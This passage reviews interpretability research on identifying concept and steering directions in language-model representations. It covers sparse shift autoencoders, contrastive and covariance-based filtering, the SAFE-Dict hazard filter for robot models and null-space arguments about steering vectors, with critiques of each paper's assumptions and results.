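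The unwanted shift can also affect another concept the researcher cares about. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, subtracted a sycophancy direction from Llama 2 7B Chat. Sycophancy fell from 85.0% to 46.0%, but warmth also fell, from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth direction at the same time raised warmth only to 30.0%. Warmth reached 42–43% when they used coordinates in which each steering vector had its own axis. This makes it easier to adjust sycophancy and warmth separately, but it doesn't change the vectors. If sycophantic answers were warmer on average in the original data, the sycophancy vector still contains warmth.

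### Synthetic data and a small language model

Rajendran and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data with two to four concepts among three to eight latent variables. They trained a network to distinguish each of n + 1 filtered datasets, with 5,000 samples each, from base data. The network's last layer had the same quadratic form as the true log ratio.

The recovered concepts fitted the true values well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 to 0.99. The average correlation between each recovered concept and its true counterpart was 0.96 to 0.98 with two concepts, but 0.86 to 0.92 with three or four. The gap suggests some mixing between concepts remained. These results show that the method can work with finite samples when the data are built to satisfy every assumption, a setting very different from text.

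The language-model experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA and is now mainly of historical interest. It used pairs of answers rather than filtered datasets, so it tested the averaging argument but not the theorem. In place of the plain average, it used a weighted average that gives more influence to pairs whose questions resemble the current question. The last column measures how far steering moved the model's word probabilities from their original values.

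| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Disturbance (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 0.00 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS direction | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Weighted mean difference | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The mean difference beat the probe weights, as expected if it is closer to a steering direction, but it disturbed the model more than four times as much, so the comparison isn't at equal strength. The further gain of 0.7 points from weighting has the same problem. Favouring similar questions also works against the averaging argument, because fewer pairs contribute to each vector and their other shifts are less likely to cancel. True answers on this benchmark also look different from false ones, so higher accuracy could partly reflect a preference for negations.

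### One-concept datasets for robots

In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a separate dataset for each of many concepts to stop robots from carrying out dangerous instructions. They study models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. They use one AI model to list the objects in the robot's training scenes, such as knives, gasoline and bowls, and another to write roughly 40 instructions for each object, such as "Carry the gasoline container from the storage shed to the garage." They then record the robot model's representations of these instructions and take their first principal component as the concept's direction.

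While the robot is running, SAFE-Dict expresses each representation as a combination of a few of these 128 directions. If the total weight on harmful concepts passes a threshold, SAFE-Dict shrinks the eight largest harmful components by 60%. On household tasks with an added hazard, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove, this reduced the share of unsafe instructions that the model OpenVLA carried out from 84.7% to 7.8%. The success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 78.6% to 75.8%.

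The design resembles the harm-only and topic-only datasets, but it doesn't meet the conditions of the n + 2 theorem. With one dataset per concept, M is a square matrix with entries only on the diagonal, so vM = 0 only if all the weights are zero. The method also doesn't compare the datasets with base data. Wen and colleagues instead prove that the first principal component converges to the right direction, assuming each set of instructions activates its concept and suppresses the others.

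The assumption therefore takes the place of the additional datasets that Rajendran and colleagues use. The examples don't fully support it, because most of the published gasoline instructions also mention a can or a container. In the theorem's terms, this dataset fixes gasoline and container together.

Wen and colleagues tested four concepts (knife, scissors, bleach bottle and gasoline) by shrinking only the component for the concept being tested. Unsafe behaviour on tasks involving that hazard fell by an average of 57.2 percentage points, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by 1.4 points. This is good evidence that a single direction can have a large effect on unsafe behaviour involving the relevant hazard.

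The check on harmless tasks is weaker evidence that the effect is specific. It kept the usual threshold, so SAFE-Dict changed a representation only when the total harm score was high. SAFE-Dict may rarely have intervened on these tasks, and if so, success would hardly have fallen no matter what the direction represented.

Another of their experiments shows that we can learn little about the directions from a drop in unsafe behaviour. When they treated all 128 concepts as equally harmful, including bowls, the robot still carried out only 8.4% of the unsafe instructions, compared with 7.8% for the normal version. But task completion on a separate benchmark of household tasks fell from 59.2% to 52.1%.

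The targeted check also lacks a comparison with the wrong concept, such as shrinking the scissors component on knife tasks. If the two directions represent separate objects, shrinking the scissors component should do little to prevent unsafe use of knives. If both mostly represent danger, or sharp things in general, it should work nearly as well as shrinking the knife component.

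## Pairs in which several features change at once

Rewriting a harmful request as a harmless one usually changes its topic or tone as well. Joshi and colleagues proved that pairs that differ in several features can still identify each concept's steering direction, as long as different combinations of features change in different pairs. Their method, the sparse shift autoencoder, doesn't require labels for what changed in each pair.

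### Explaining each difference with few changes

An ordinary sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of vectors and approximates each representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each vector will stand for one concept, but nothing in the training guarantees it. A sparse shift autoencoder does the same with the difference between two representations. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, the two texts are "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object stay the same, so they drop out of the subtraction and leave

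difference = δ₁a₁ + … + δₙaₙ.

Here n is the number of concepts that change in some pairs, aᵢ is the steering direction for concept i, and δᵢ is the amount by which concept i changes in a given pair. Some of the δᵢ are usually zero.

The encoder turns each difference into n numbers, which are its estimates of the changes. The decoder multiplies each number by a learned vector and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero estimates per pair. The proof requires this limit to equal the true average number of concepts that change. Researchers don't know that number in practice, so Joshi and colleagues chose settings for which training runs with different random starting weights agreed closely. They also limited the total size of the estimates instead of the number of nonzero ones, because a count is hard to optimise.

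The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The representation is a linear function of the concepts.
- The steering directions of the n concepts are linearly independent. There can't be more of them than the representation has entries.
- The changes span all n dimensions, so no concept's change is the same weighted sum of the others in every pair.
- For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, with no fixed relation between the concepts that change in a pair.

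The variability condition, the first part of the last assumption, allows concepts to be correlated and can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts.

### Why steering needs more than a linear map

The first three assumptions are enough to identify the concepts up to a linear map. Each learned vector is then some mixture of the true steering directions, and the data don't determine which mixture. Suppose only harm and tone change, with directions a_h and a_n. An autoencoder without the sparsity limit could learn v₁ = a_h + a_n and v₂ = a_h − a_n, because

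δ_h·a_h + δ_n·a_n = ½(δ_h + δ_n)·v₁ + ½(δ_h − δ_n)·v₂.

The reconstruction is perfect, but neither vector changes only harm. Adding v₁ to a representation raises both harm and tone, and adding v₂ raises harm and lowers tone. Separating the two concepts would require pairs in which one concept changes at a time, and the method is meant to work without such pairs.

The sparsity limit rules out the mixture if the pairs are varied enough. Representing a pair that changes only harm takes both v₁ and v₂ but only one of the true directions. The proof, which Joshi and colleagues adapted from work by Lachapelle and others, generalises this. A coordinate that mixes several concepts is nonzero whenever any of them changes, unless the changes cancel exactly, which has probability zero if they are continuous. Under the variability condition, every mixture therefore raises the average number of nonzero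 coordinates above the limit. The directions are then determined except for their order and scale.

### Harm, topic and tone

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of pairs that change harm and topic, pairs that change harm and tone, and pairs that change topic and tone. The differences from each kind of pair lie in the plane through the vectors of the two features that change. The harm-topic plane and the harm-tone plane intersect in a line, which gives the direction of the harm vector. The other two intersections give the directions of the topic and tone vectors.

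In a comparison dataset, some pairs change both harm and topic, and the rest change only tone. For each feature, the table lists the other features that change in pairs where that feature stays the same.

| Unchanged feature | Pairs {harm, topic}, {harm, tone}, {topic, tone} | Pairs {harm, topic}, {tone} |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | topic, tone | tone |
| Topic | harm, tone | tone |
| Tone | harm, topic | harm, topic |

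The variability condition requires both of the other features in every cell. The first design satisfies it, but the second fails it for harm and topic because they always change together.

Counting nonzero coordinates gives the same result. In the first design, the true concepts need two nonzero coordinates per pair. If harm + topic replaces harm as a coordinate, it is nonzero in all three kinds of pair, and the average rises to 7/3. In the second design, harm + topic is nonzero in exactly the same pairs as harm was, so the average doesn't change and the sparsity limit can't exclude the replacement. After this replacement, the vector for "topic" becomes a_topic − a_harm, and adding it changes the topic and lowers harm. The pairs still identify the tone vector, but they determine only the plane that contains the other two vectors.

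The proof also implies more specific conditions than the theorem. The pairs determine harm's steering direction if, for each of the other features, some pairs change harm but not that feature. They determine harm's reading direction, within the space that the differences span, if, for each of the other features, some pairs change that feature but not harm.

| Kinds of pair | Harm's steering direction | Harm's reading direction |
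|---|---|---|
| {harm, topic}, {harm, tone}, {topic, tone} | determined | determined |
| {harm, topic}, {harm, tone} | determined | not determined |
| {harm, topic}, {topic, tone} | not determined | determined |
| {harm, topic}, {tone} | not determined | not determined |

Ordinary safe/unsafe pairs all differ in harm, so if they also differ in anything else, they resemble the second row at best. They may be enough for steering, but a monitor for harm also requires the pairs described earlier, in which both examples are equally harmful and only other features differ.

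Identification can also fail when the changes do not vary continuously. Suppose harm and topic can each change only by 1 or −1. When both change, either their sum or their difference is zero, so the change has one nonzero entry in the coordinates harm + topic and harm − topic, but two in the true coordinates. If more than half the pairs in the first design change both harm and topic, the wrong coordinates are sparser overall, and the sparsity limit favours them.

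Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can easily make pairs by drawing any two texts from an existing dataset. But under the theorem, a concept is unchanged only if its value is exactly the same in both texts. Two arbitrary requests will almost never be equally harmful or equally alarming in tone, so nearly every concept would change in nearly every pair.

### Scores on simple and realistic data

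Joshi and colleagues trained the method on final-layer representations from two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They measured identifiability with the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute correlation between each concept and its matched learned coordinate. Each concept is matched with a different coordinate so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible. A score of 1 means that every concept correlates perfectly with its coordinate.

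The table gives the Gemma results. GemmaScope is a public set of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on a large amount of text. The linear probe used the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language, gender or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Words that change between English and French or German | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
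| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Biographies | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.973 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |

The largest advantage, 0.905 against 0.576, is for what Joshi and colleagues call correlated concepts. But each of those pairs involves only one translation, into or out of French or German, so the result shows that the method can handle related concepts but doesn't test whether it can untangle several changes in one pair. The words that change language, gender or both are the more relevant test, and there the advantage over GemmaScope is only 0.05. Both datasets contain one or two hundred pairs of single words, and the changes are all-or-nothing, so they don't meet the continuity requirement. The good scores suggest that the method can work outside the theorem's assumptions, at least on very simple data.

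On refusal, the method is barely better than GemmaScope and far behind the probe. The probe's scores of 0.900 and 1.000 show that a linear function can recover most or all of the information in the refusal and sycophancy labels. The autoencoder used the same representations but didn't put this information in a single coordinate. It would have done so with unlimited data and perfect training if the assumptions held. An assumption therefore probably fails, though too few examples or imperfect training could also contribute. The theorem doesn't bound the error when an assumption fails. Without labels, a researcher would not have known that the guarantee didn't hold, because the reconstruction error was close to zero on all the datasets.

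The variability condition may well be the one that fails. The refusal and sycophancy data come from the multiple-choice questions of Rimsky and colleagues, where the two members of a pair differ in both behaviour and answer letter. If Joshi and colleagues kept that format, both features change in every pair. If each letter goes with the behaviour in half the pairs, the differences are 2a_b + 2a_l and 2a_b − 2a_l, where a_b is the behaviour vector and a_l the letter vector. The sparsest explanation uses one learned vector for each difference, and neither vector represents the behaviour alone. If the pairs appear in both orders, the coordinate for either vector has a correlation of 0.71 with the behaviour. That is close to the sycophancy score, but the refusal score is lower, so the change in letter can't be the whole explanation.

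*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that the metric's score can rise as the true concepts become more correlated, even if the learned coordinates remain just as mixed. For example, suppose a coordinate is the sum of harm and topic, each with variance 1 and with correlation ρ between them. Its correlation with harm is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 when harm and topic are uncorrelated and 0.95 when ρ is 0.8. A high score on correlated data is therefore weak evidence that the concepts have been separated. This is less of a problem when comparing methods on the same data.

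The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder exactly that many coordinates, the scores were 0.93 to 0.99. With more coordinates, the scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.76, but steering accuracy improved. Joshi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the lower scores reflect more mixing.

The test of steering accuracy compared each steered representation with that of a real text in which only the target concept had changed. Sparse shift autoencoders generally did best. Their English-to-French direction, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. On those words, ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

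In another test, they used the biographies to find a gender direction and added it while Gemma continued sentences about male-dominated jobs. Female pronouns became common at a lower strength than with GemmaScope, but some continuations were odd. After "The chief executive officer walked into the boardroom and", one began "her smile was as bright". That suggests the vector mostly promotes the words "she" and "her". The researchers added it in the last layer, where the model has almost no processing left to use a change of gender in any other way.

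### Tests with known concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* gives a more independent test, although it shares two authors with the original work. The researchers used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then made positive sentiment and the science domain occur together increasingly often. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on representations from the same two models and compared them with supervised probes.

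Probes had the highest mean correlation coefficient until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.9. The researchers therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for, as people searching for harm or honesty usually do. Sparse shift autoencoders were the best unsupervised method or close to it.

The scores of sparse shift autoencoders stayed about the same even when positive sentiment and science always occurred together. The paper presents this result as a prediction of the theory, but the variability condition fails in that case because the two concepts never change separately. The scores can stay steady even if the method doesn't separate the concepts, since a coordinate that mixes two concepts equally can still have a correlation of 0.71 with each.

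More detailed measures showed that most features (the coordinates of an autoencoder) were sensitive to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes generally needed about ten features before their performance stopped improving. The low scores therefore seemed to come from splitting each concept across features rather than mixing concepts within a feature, and the researchers expected that steering one feature would not affect the other concepts.

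For each concept, the researchers took the feature that correlated best with it, set that feature to five times its maximum value, and used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. They defined selectivity as the change in the target concept divided by the total change in the other concepts.

| Method, with weakly correlated training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
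| Standard sparse autoencoder (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K sparse autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.37 means that the unintended changes add up to 2.7 times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other values, such as past tense and the fantasy domain, so the average unintended change is roughly a third as large as the intended one. The Top-K method, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest features, has no identifiability guarantee but was more selective than the sparse shift autoencoder in both models.

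Choosing features by correlation could explain some of this. Correlation measures how well a feature detects a concept, whereas steering uses the feature's decoder vector. Some data determine the direction for detecting a concept or the direction for steering it, but not both. The paper also cites evidence that the features that best detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that best control it in the output.

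Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 or higher. This additivity doesn't show that either steering vector changes only its intended feature. In the linear example, the effects of a_h + a_n and a_h − a_n also add exactly, even though each vector changes both harm and tone.

### Naming the recovered directions

Even when all the assumptions hold, a sparse shift autoencoder returns its directions unlabelled and in arbitrary order. Joshi and colleagues suggest identifying each one by adding it to the model's representations and reading the text the model then generates. This is practical for a few directions, but it depends on the researcher recognising the concept from its effects.

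Labels are an alternative, and *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) works out how many are needed. The method regresses each named concept on all the learned coordinates using the Group Lasso, whose penalty pushes the weights of irrelevant coordinates towards zero. A large weight suggests that a coordinate represents the named concept. The method then assigns one coordinate to each concept to maximize the total weight.

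Suppose each concept is a multiple of one coordinate, plus noise with variance σ² in the labels. If d is the number of coordinates and δ is the acceptable chance of any wrong match, a sufficient number of labelled examples is

n = 64c²σ²(1 + √(8 log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E².

E is half the size of the smallest true weight, and c depends on the correlations between coordinates, with c = 1 if they are uncorrelated. With weights of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, about 130 labelled examples are enough for 10 coordinates and about 230 for 1,000. The number of examples grows slowly with the number of coordinates, d, because d appears only inside a logarithm.

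The formula requires many more labels when coordinates are correlated. The theorem applies only if every correlation between two coordinates is below 1/14, or about 0.07. At 0.05, c is 9, so the guarantee requires 81 times as many labels, or more than 10,000 for 10 coordinates. Harm and refusal are surely more correlated than that in most data. Fokkema and colleagues found that the method still worked at much higher correlations in simulations, but the guarantee doesn't cover those cases.

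The tests of the matching used simulated and image data, not language models. The table shows the share of wrong matches with the linear version of the method. The first two rows use the same simulated data but different ways of learning the coordinates.

| Source of the coordinates | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
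| Simulated data, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |

Naming the coordinates takes few labels when they are already well separated, as in the first row. In the second row, the method matched every coordinate correctly once it had 10,000 labels, but the matched coordinates explained only 28% of the variance in the true variables. Labels can show which coordinate is closest to harm, but this kind of matching can't make that coordinate a more accurate measure of harm.

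The labelled examples must also distinguish the candidate coordinates. If harm and refusal always occur together in the examples, the researcher could give either coordinate the name "harm". But naming a coordinate is easier than finding a direction, because the researcher only has to choose from a fixed list. With clean coordinates and accurate labels, a few harmful requests that the model accepts could be enough to show which coordinate represents harm.

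### Splitting an unsafe vector into parts

Other researchers start with a mean-difference direction that probably mixes several concepts and try to remove the unwanted ones. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split such a vector into parts. Its safety experiment uses a dataset that grades responses by severity, and compares responses in the most severe category with safe ones.

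The researchers recorded a representation for every token of each response. They matched each representation from an unsafe response with the most similar one from a safe response in the same batch, and subtracted. This should cancel some of what the two tokens have in common. They trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 coordinates, about four of them active at a time, to reconstruct these differences. They then steered the model with each of the 16 resulting vectors, had a language model describe the effect, and kept the vectors with clear, relevant and distinct descriptions.

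The remaining vectors had descriptions such as cyberattacks, explosives, propaganda and emotional manipulation. Others made the model call a request illegal or decline to give details, so the "unsafe" vector seems to have contained a component for rejecting requests. Removing that component changed the model's behaviour much more in middle layers than in later ones.

To test whether each part had a consistent effect, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model on 128 instructions, had a language model name the concept that steering introduced each time, and measured how similar the names were. The parts scored higher on average than the original vector in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the middle of a Llama model, for example, the average was 0.55 for the parts of the unsafe vector and 0.19 for the whole vector. Applying the same selection procedure to random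 difference vectors also raised the scores, but usually by less.

A part can have a consistent effect and still combine several concepts. Every difference in the safety data runs from safe to unsafe, so harm changes in all of them. Suppose some differences equal a_harm + a_hacking and others a_harm + a_explosives. The sparsest explanation uses one vector for each sum, and both vectors contain harm. A language model would probably describe them as "hacking" and "explosives" every time, so each would appear to represent a single concept. This may be why the method found many topics but no general harm vector.

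Hiramatsu and colleagues also replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences as possible. The resulting vectors were about as consistent as before but had different descriptions. In a later layer of the Llama model, the autoencoder's vectors concerned disruption, emotional grooming, hacking and explosives, while the only vector left from singular value decomposition made the model use the word "online". We therefore can't use consistency to determine which set is correct. The researchers acknowledge that the autoencoder's decomposition isn't unique and depends on the starting weights, the sample and the number of coordinates.

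### Filtering with other concepts

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use data about other concepts to decide what to remove. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, starts from the target concept's average representation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. Call this displacement D. For each concept, the method also computes a scatter matrix S, which records how far its examples lie from the common mean in every direction. It then forms

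M = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts),

finds the k eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and keeps only the part of D that lies in their span. These are directions along which the target's examples are far from the common mean and the other concepts' examples are not. The researcher chooses r and k, and a higher r removes more of the shared variation.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first axis be the concept and the second the topic. The target's examples all lie at (1, 2), so D is 63 degrees from the concept axis. The other concepts' examples vary only in topic, with a scatter of 9. With r = 1 and k = 1, M has rows (1, 2) and (2, −5), and its leading eigenvector is about (1, 0.3), so the filtered vector is 17 degrees from the concept axis. Raising r to 10 reduces the angle to about 1 degree.

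Xenos and colleagues tested this by planting a topic in the data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, so that about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Filtering, which used no topic labels, reduced the cosine to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543. Directly removing the known topic direction gave a score of 0.583. This is good evidence that the method can remove a confounding topic when it appears as variation shared with other concepts.

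The method also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task, which covered AxBench concepts, personality, emotion and truthfulness. On AxBench, though, asking the model to focus on the concept worked better. Most of the method's benefit came from adding 5 to 10 other concepts. These scores measure how well a vector produces the target behaviour in fluent text, so they don't show that the vector is free of every nuisance feature.

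The choice of other concepts matters for safety. For example, fraud, violence and weapons all involve harm. If fraud is the target and the other two are the comparison concepts, the filter may remove harm and leave whatever is specific to fraud, such as money.

### When features never vary apart

None of these methods can separate harm from topic if the two change by the same amount in every example, because the data then depend only on the sum of the two vectors, as with the confounded mean difference.

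In the filtering example, suppose the other concepts don't vary in topic. Their scatter is then zero, M has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its leading eigenvector is D. The filter removes nothing, whatever the value of r. The sparse autoencoder of Hiramatsu and colleagues would likewise learn one vector for the sum of harm and topic, since a second vector would only make the explanation less sparse.

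If harm and topic always change in the same pairs but by varying amounts, the data determine the plane that contains both vectors. Linear independent component analysis could find the two vectors within that plane only if the sizes of the two changes were independent. This is doubtful because more harmful requests probably also tend to differ more in topic from their harmless versions. Adding pairs in which only the topic changes would identify the topic vector without assuming independence, and adding pairs in which only harm changes would identify the harm vector.

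## Different directions with the same effect on behaviour

All the methods so far are attempts to recover the right direction by choosing better data. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that steering directions are never unique, because infinitely many vectors change a model's output in the same way. Their argument concerns one of the three questions in the first section, whether behaviour determines the direction.

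### The null-space argument

A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it computes probabilities. If steering adds αv to the representation for a prompt x, and the strength α is small, the logits respond almost linearly:

new logits ≈ old logits + α·J(x)v.

J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the representation. Suppose a nonzero vector n satisfies J(x)n = 0. Such vectors make up the null space of J(x). For any number β,

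J(x)(v + βn) = J(x)v + β·J(x)n = J(x)v.

So v and v + βn change the logits equally, although they point in different directions unless n is parallel to v. Since β can be any number, there are infinitely many such vectors. If the representation has d entries and J(x) has rank k, the null space has d − k dimensions.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only where the linear approximation holds, as Venkatesh and Kurapath say. A large β takes the representation outside that range, so the proof doesn't establish an infinite family for a real model.

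The proof also requires an exact null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer one from a low effective rank, which counts only the singular values above some threshold. (A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a particular direction.) Adding β times a direction with a small singular value σ changes the logits by βσ, which becomes noticeable once β is large enough. An approximate null space therefore gives only a limited range of nearly equivalent vectors.

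The last step of the model has no exact null space if the condition for the theorem on next-token prediction holds, because adding any nonzero vector then changes at least one comparison between tokens.

For earlier layers, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. In Llama, the largest singular value of a single layer's Jacobian was typically 100 to 1,000 times the smallest in the middle layers, and up to about a million times the smallest elsewhere. Because these ratios are finite, each layer's Jacobian is invertible and so is their product, which means no direction disappears completely before the final layer.

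However, the product is extremely uneven across directions. From Llama's first layer to its last, its effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096, using a definition that weights directions by their share of the total effect. So for a single prompt, there does seem to be a large approximate null space.

### One null space for all prompts

The Jacobian depends on the prompt, but researchers use the same steering vector for many prompts. To be undetectable, n must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Suppose a representation has three entries, and the output depends only on the first entry for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each null space has two dimensions, but they share only the direction (0, 0, 1). A third prompt whose output depends on the third entry would eliminate that direction too. If every prompt's Jacobian had rank 57 and the outputs depended on unrelated directions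 for different prompts, 72 prompts would eliminate the shared null space in 4,096 dimensions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that varied prompts could in principle shrink the shared null space. They expect this space to persist because all prompts probe the same subspace, but they didn't compute the Jacobians that would test this.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a more suitable quantity, the effective rank of the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over prompts. For any vector n,

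nᵀ·average[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]·n = average[|J(x)n|²],

which is zero only if n has no first-order effect on any of the prompts. They estimate that about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions are active in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which would leave only 14% inactive. The estimate is very rough. It comes indirectly from counting the sparse-autoencoder features that affect the output, and its 95% interval, 545 to 5,130, extends well past the number of dimensions. The size of the shared null space therefore remains uncertain.

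Averaging the Jacobians themselves can miss directions that affect the output. If n raises a logit for half the prompts and lowers it equally for the rest, its average effect is zero even though it changes every output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) averages Jacobians over 1,000 prompts to separate a representation's general effect from its use in one context. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) use the same kind of average to divide representations into "live" directions, which affect the output most, and "quiet" ones. They warn that the quiet directions aren't necessarily an exact null space.

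### Estimating the null space from activations

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by counting the singular values above 0.01 in the covariance matrix of representations on 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. They report that roughly 94% of Llama's dimensions and 86% of Qwen's are inert, but their formula, (d − rank)/d, would give about 99% and 93%. The published figures match the formula with 1,000 in place of d.

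The small sample is a more serious problem. With one representation per prompt, the covariance matrix from 200 prompts has a rank of at most 199. The method would therefore classify at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90% of Qwen's 2,048 as inert even if the output responded strongly to all of them.

More prompts wouldn't fix the covariance method, because covariance measures how representations vary between prompts, not how the representations affect the output. For example, if only the first entry of a representation varies but the output depends only on the second, the method would wrongly classify the second entry as having no effect on the output.

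Something similar happens in real models. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that trained steering vectors have only 1% to 2% of their squared length in the tenth of dimensions where activations vary most, while a random vector would have about 10% there. The covariance method could therefore count most of an effective steering vector as inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that their estimated null space matches the Jacobian's. Some informal evidence does suggest that variance and influence are related. One researcher found that random vectors affected GPT-2 more if they had the same covariance as its activations.

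### Random vectors and trait scores

In their main experiments, Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether adding a random perpendicular vector changes the effect of steering. They used 50 contrastive pairs to compute a mean-difference vector v for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered the middle layer of both models with v, and then with v + u, where u was a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Classifiers scored the texts that the models generated for 100 test prompts.

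The researchers compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 texts from the same distribution would give an average d of about 0.11, so these results are little evidence that u changed the traits.

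But u may have been too short to matter. The paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding u would turn the vector by only 6 degrees. The researchers also tested strengths up to α = 3, but α scales v and u equally, so the angle stays the same.

Even a long u could leave the trait scores unchanged without lying in the null space. For a given prompt, a formality score has a single gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. To first order, moving within the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to that gradient leaves the score unchanged, even if movement in any direction changes the full output. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it should have little effect on formality.

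Some results exceeded the researchers' threshold. In a test with 50 random directions, the average Cohen's d was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In another test, which compared different kinds of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the 0.7 to greater variance in the classifier scores. But Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance alone should make it smaller.

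They also compared the mean difference with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the absolute value of d was at most about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was only 0.19.

This comparison doesn't include scores for unsteered text, so it's possible that neither vector changed the traits much. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so adding it is as likely to lower a trait as to raise it. If the principal components had strong effects, some of the ten comparisons should have shown large differences. None did, which suggests the effects were weak.

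### What the logit test shows

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the logits directly, this time using vectors of the same length as v. Here, w is the perpendicular vector and z is a separate random vector. The table gives distances between logits for five of their ten combinations of model and trait. The last column is calculated from the first two distances.

| Model and trait | No steering vs v | v vs v + w | v vs z | Expected v vs z if the effects are unrelated |
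|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 | 239.1 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 147.0 |

Adding w to v moved Qwen's logits by 85% to 105% as much as steering itself did, and Llama's by 54% to 84%. If w were in the null space, adding it would not have moved the logits at all.

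The researchers focus on the ratio of the second distance to the third, which was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. They interpret values below 1 as evidence that perpendicular vectors disrupt the output less than random ones. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to v, so w and z are nearly the same kind of vector. The ratio is below 1 because v + w still contains the original steering vector v, whereas z replaces it.

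Suppose v, w and z each change the logits by the same amount E, in unrelated directions. In the linear approximation, the two distances are

|J(v + w) − Jv| = |Jw| = E

|Jz − Jv| = √(E² + E²) = √2·E.

Their ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, which is close to all of Qwen's results. If v changes the logits by B and the other two vectors each change them by P, the expected distance between v and z is √(B² + P²). This estimate is within about 7% of the measured distance in nine of the ten cases and 15% too high in the other. Llama's ratios are lower mainly because v has a larger effect than w. The results are therefore what we would expect from unrelated vectors that all affect the output.

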